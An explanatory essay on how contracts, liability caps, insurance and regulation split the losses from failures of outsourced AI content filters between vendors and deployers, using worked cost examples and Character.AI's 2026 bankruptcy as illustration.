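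Suppose the company pays $12,000 a year for the filter and $200,000 to the family, and the filter misses 30% of harmful messages. If the vendor warranted a miss rate of no more than 10%, the company can claim the $200,000, but it has to show that a filter as good as the promised one would have stopped this answer. A cap at one year's fees cuts the claim to $12,000. If the vendor disclaimed all warranties, the company may get nothing. An uncapped indemnity for harmful content would return the whole $200,000 without any argument about miss rates.

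Liability caps usually have exceptions, which Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) counts among the standard parts of such a clause. A vendor might accept unlimited liability for leaking personal data and keep the cap for everything else. If the cap equals the fees paid, a customer of a free filter could recover nothing.

### The clauses in current AI contracts

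Articles on AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. The consultant Sneider credits the figure to "TermScout / Stanford CodeX" and rates its credibility as high. The data came from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, by Mack, reports the figure, and CodeX, a Stanford center for legal technology, published the article. Mack describes the data as a sampling of contracts but does not say how many there were or how TermScout chose them, so the figure cannot establish how common caps are. Even if it is accurate, it is close to the 81% that Mack gives for ordinary online software, so it would not show that AI vendors are unusual.

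Mack (2025), *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*, also reports larger gaps, though these figures come from the same sample and need the same caution. In it, 17% of AI contracts include a warranty that the product matches its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software contracts. Indemnities against third-party intellectual property claims appear in 33% of AI contracts and 58% of ordinary ones. Vendors argue that a strict warranty is hard to honor because AI models are probabilistic and keep changing. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch every message, but a vendor can still promise a miss rate on an agreed set of test messages.

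The indemnities that AI vendors offer often cover copyright claims, as Microsoft's does, and would not help with a claim over an injured student. According to Sneider, OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities also exclude misuse and changes made by the customer, while Salesforce does not indemnify what its AI writes at all.

PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* reports that JPMorgan, Nasdaq, and smaller vendors such as Docker and Splunk are rewriting their terms. Some of the new clauses disclaim responsibility for third-party AI inside a vendor's product. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes, so it gains from customers' alarm. But such a clause would matter to a deployer that buys a filter through a reseller, because the reseller would disclaim the classifier's mistakes and the classifier's maker would have no contract with the deployer.

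### Testing that nobody pays for

A cap also affects how careful the vendor is. Suppose a filter failure could cause $20 million of harm, with a 4% chance each year. Extra testing would cost the vendor $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. It would prevent an average of $600,000 of harm a year (3% of $20 million), so the testing is well worth doing.

The vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, $120,000, so the testing saves the vendor 3% of that, or $3,600. The deployer can lose at most its $5 million in assets, so the testing saves it $150,000.

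| Company | Most it can lose | Average yearly saving from testing | Worth $200,000 to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor with the cap | $120,000 | $3,600 | No |
| Deployer with $5 million | $5 million | $150,000 | No |
| Vendor and deployer together | $5.12 million | $153,600 | No |
| Deployer able to pay $20 million | $20 million | About $600,000 | Yes, if it can verify the testing |

Even if the vendor and the smaller deployer split the cost of testing, they would spend more on it than they saved. The injured people would bear most of the remaining loss.

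A deployer that could pay the whole $20 million would pay the vendor $200,000 to do the testing. But a vendor that skipped the testing would keep the $200,000 and add only $3,600 to its own expected losses. The deployer should therefore pay only if it can verify the testing, for example through an audit.

The example leaves out the vendor's other customers. If the same testing protected 56 deployers with identical contracts and risks, the vendor would save 56 × $3,600, or just over $200,000, and would have a reason to test despite the cap. Fear of losing customers after a scandal also gives it a reason to test. The cap therefore weakens the vendor's incentive most for testing that only one deployer needs, such as checking the slang that Polish pupils use.

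#### Cheapest prevention, and defendants who cannot pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. In the example, that is the vendor, because it has the training data and the classifier, and a deployer might have to spend far more to find the same faults from outside. The deployer can prevent other faults more cheaply, such as those caused by its own threshold, which it can correct in minutes.

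If both companies could pay for the whole harm, and each could check the other's work, it would matter less which one the law held liable, because the testing would happen either way. A vendor liable for $20 million would test to save itself $600,000, and a deployer with the same liability would pay the vendor to test.

That reasoning fails when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Because they ignore any liability above what they own, they take too little care and start risky activities they should avoid. The deployer with $5 million expects to lose $200,000 a year on an untested product (4% of $5 million), although the expected harm is $800,000. If the product earned $500,000 a year, the deployer would launch it, even though the expected harm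 exceeds the earnings.

Shavell also found that the problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company pays nothing under negligence if an accident happens. Under strict liability, the deployer needs about $6.7 million at stake before testing is worth $200,000 to it (3% of $6.7 million). Under negligence, $5 million is enough, because testing removes the whole 4% risk of having to pay. This advantage depends on whether a court can tell that the deployer did not test. The EU's new product liability rules do not require proof of carelessness, so European deployers will need more at stake to have the same incentive.

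### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the deployer of the chatbot app in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It faced injury suits and could not pay its debts. There is no indication that it had outsourced its filter.

The injury suits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also repeats figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration, according to which the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million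 a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Even without the lawsuits, it would probably have run out of money eventually.

Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts Character.ai's assets at $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts above $50 million. At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The first bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two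 bids therefore bring in at most about $45 million in cash, and bankruptcy costs will reduce what is left for creditors.

The company asked the court to approve a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs signed a contract in November, before the auction raised the price. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), that contract required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale closed. It did not commit the buyer to any safety rules afterward, although the company says the buyer will maintain its safety standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

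If the court approves such terms, the app can continue under a new owner, while people it injured earlier can claim only against what remains of the old company. They usually share that money with the other unsecured creditors. In a hypothetical case with $30 million left to cover $60 million in unsecured claims, a family owed $2 million would get $1 million.

The families who settled with Character.AI in January had also sued Google, which is much richer. Shavell's remedies include extending liability to a second party that has assets and some control over the first. A family with a claim against a bankrupt deployer may recover little unless such a party is also liable.

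Shavell's model also predicts that a company takes less care as its assets shrink. Character.AI does not clearly fit the prediction. Before it went bankrupt, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though it was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators.

### Higher caps for safety failures

A deployer could ask for a higher cap that applies only to safety failures. A vendor with enough at stake will test without anyone checking on it, but a modest increase does little. Tripling the cap in the example to $360,000 raises the vendor's saving from testing from $3,600 to $10,800. To justify $200,000 of testing, the cap would have to be about $6.7 million, or 56 years of fees.

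A vendor that accepted such a cap would have to charge more, because its costs would rise by about $260,000 a year. Testing would account for $200,000 of that, and the rest would cover the larger claims it might have to pay. The deployer with $5 million would refuse the higher price because it would gain only $150,000 from the testing, but a wealthy deployer would agree to it. Higher caps therefore work best where the deployer can pay for the harm, or where many customers share the cost of testing. Raising a cap above the vendor's own assets gives the deployer no extra protection.

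A law could make vendors bear losses even when a deployer with little money would not pay for that protection. IAPP reports that a 2020 European Parliament resolution called for a ban on contract clauses that exclude liability for AI, even between businesses. But a ban would also stop careful bargains. A poison center, for example, could no longer accept more of the risk in return for a cheaper filter that it tests itself.

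### Service credits

A service credit is a discount the vendor owes when its service falls short. Mack suggests credits as one remedy for a broken warranty, along with retraining the model or ending the contract. Credits are easy to apply to outages because both companies can see when the filter was down and the deployer does not have to prove any loss.

Credits can influence a vendor more than a cap does, even though they are small compared with a $20 million harm, because the vendor pays them whenever it performs badly and not only after a rare disaster. Suppose the contract refunds each month's fee if the filter misses more than 10% of an agreed test set, and that an untested filter always fails while a tested one always passes. Skipping the testing then costs the vendor $120,000 a year in refunds, compared with $3,600 under the cap alone. That is still less than the $200,000 cost of testing,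 but refunds to two customers with the same clause would exceed it.

The weakness is that the vendor will improve whatever the credit measures. If it knows the test messages, it can train the filter on them and leave everything else unchanged. The deployer has to keep the messages secret and change them regularly, which is hard with a hosted filter because every test sends them to the vendor. Credits also pay nothing to an injured user. A contract should therefore state that accepting a credit does not end the deployer's right to claim for a larger loss.

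### Compulsory insurance

A deployer with $5 million has little reason to insure against a $20 million claim. At a fair price, full cover for an untested product costs $800,000 a year, and three quarters of that pays for losses the deployer would never bear. Shavell credits Calabresi with first pointing out this weak motive to insure. A law can overcome it by requiring insurance before launch.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover makes companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and set the price accordingly. In the example, if the insurer could observe the vendor's testing, a fair premium would fall from $800,000 to $200,000. The deployer would save $600,000, so it would be willing to pay for the testing.

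If the insurer cannot observe the testing, it charges the same premium whether or not the deployer tests, so the insured deployer gains nothing by paying for testing. Requiring insurance can therefore reduce testing. An uninsured deployer with $10 million would save $300,000 through testing and would buy it if it could verify the work. If a law then required the deployer to insure fully with an insurer that checks nothing, it would stop buying testing.

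Shavell compares this with requiring a minimum level of assets, which does not weaken incentives in the same way. But a $6.7 million minimum, enough to make testing worthwhile, would shut out the five-person homework company however careful it was. Insurance could let the company stay in business if it could afford the premium.

Shavell adds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when the people a company might injure are its own customers, because customers will pay less for a dangerous product. This argument applies poorly to a homework helper, since parents can't know a filter's miss rate. It would apply better to a hospital that buys a chatbot for its staff and can demand test results.

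#### What insurers exclude and cover

Some insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a company's general liability policy, the policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The homework company could lose its cover for the student's injury because a chatbot generated the answer. The filter vendor might keep its cover because a classifier only scores text, but an insurer could argue that the injury still arose from the chatbot.

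Specialist insurers have moved in the other direction. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The assessment lets the insurer observe how well the system works, and in Shavell's model compulsory insurance is desirable when insurers can do this. A law requiring every deployer to insure would be premature if only a few insurers could make such assessments, because the others would either refuse small deployers or charge them all the same high price.

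### A regulator's penalty on both companies

A regulator could fine the vendor for skipping required tests and the deployer for failing to check, without waiting for an injury. The FDA can similarly act against both a laboratory and a drug's owner. If inspectors examined one vendor in ten each year, a fine of about $2 million would be enough to make the testing worthwhile in the example, since a 10% chance of paying it costs $200,000 on average.

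Fining both companies also gives each a reason to watch the other, whatever their contract says.

The argument against required testing is that the regulator has to know which tests are worth requiring. Shavell makes this point about safety regulation in general, and it applies strongly to filters because new ways of getting around them keep appearing. A company that follows the rules also does not pay for the harm that remains, so regulation alone does not discourage products that are dangerous even when tested. Large fines, like large claims, are limited by what the vendor can pay, and a vendor with $500,000 cannot pay $2 million. A regulator with the power to take the filter off the market would have more influence over such a vendor.

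### Shares fixed by who controlled the failed step

The companies can also agree in advance that each will bear the losses from the steps it controls. Mack describes a similar idea, an indemnity in tiers that separates risks the vendor controls, risks the two share, and risks from the customer's changes. For a filter, the shares might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Who bears the loss |
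|---|---|---|
| The vendor changed the classifier without notice and it began to miss threats | Vendor | Vendor |
| The deployer raised the threshold and let a flagged answer through | Deployer | Deployer |
| The filter timed out, and the deployer's code ignored the error entry | Both | Half each |
| The filter missed 30% of harmful messages instead of the promised 10% | Vendor, for the excess | Vendor two thirds, deployer one third |

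In the last row, 10 of every 30 missed messages are within the rate that the deployer accepted when it bought the filter, and the other 20 result from the vendor breaking its promise. Nobody can tell which kind a particular missed message was, so it is fair on average for the deployer to bear a third of the loss and the vendor two thirds.

Allocating losses by type of failure follows Calabresi's principle more closely than a single rule would, because the company that can correct a fault most cheaply usually pays for it. It also gives the deployer a reason to control its own settings, which a full indemnity from the vendor would weaken.

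Each company's share of the loss is only as reliable as the evidence of whose step failed, and arguing over a $20,000 loss could cost more than the loss itself. The contract should specify who bears the loss if records are missing, and the fairest choice is the company that promised to keep them.

A vendor that controls a filtering step may also be unable to pay for its failure. If the vendor is liable for the whole $20 million loss and has that much to lose, testing cuts its expected loss by $600,000. A vendor with only $2 million cuts its expected loss by $60,000, so it still skips the testing. Shavell suspected that a combination of remedies would work best, and insurance could fill this gap if the insurer inspects the vendor's tests before setting the premium.
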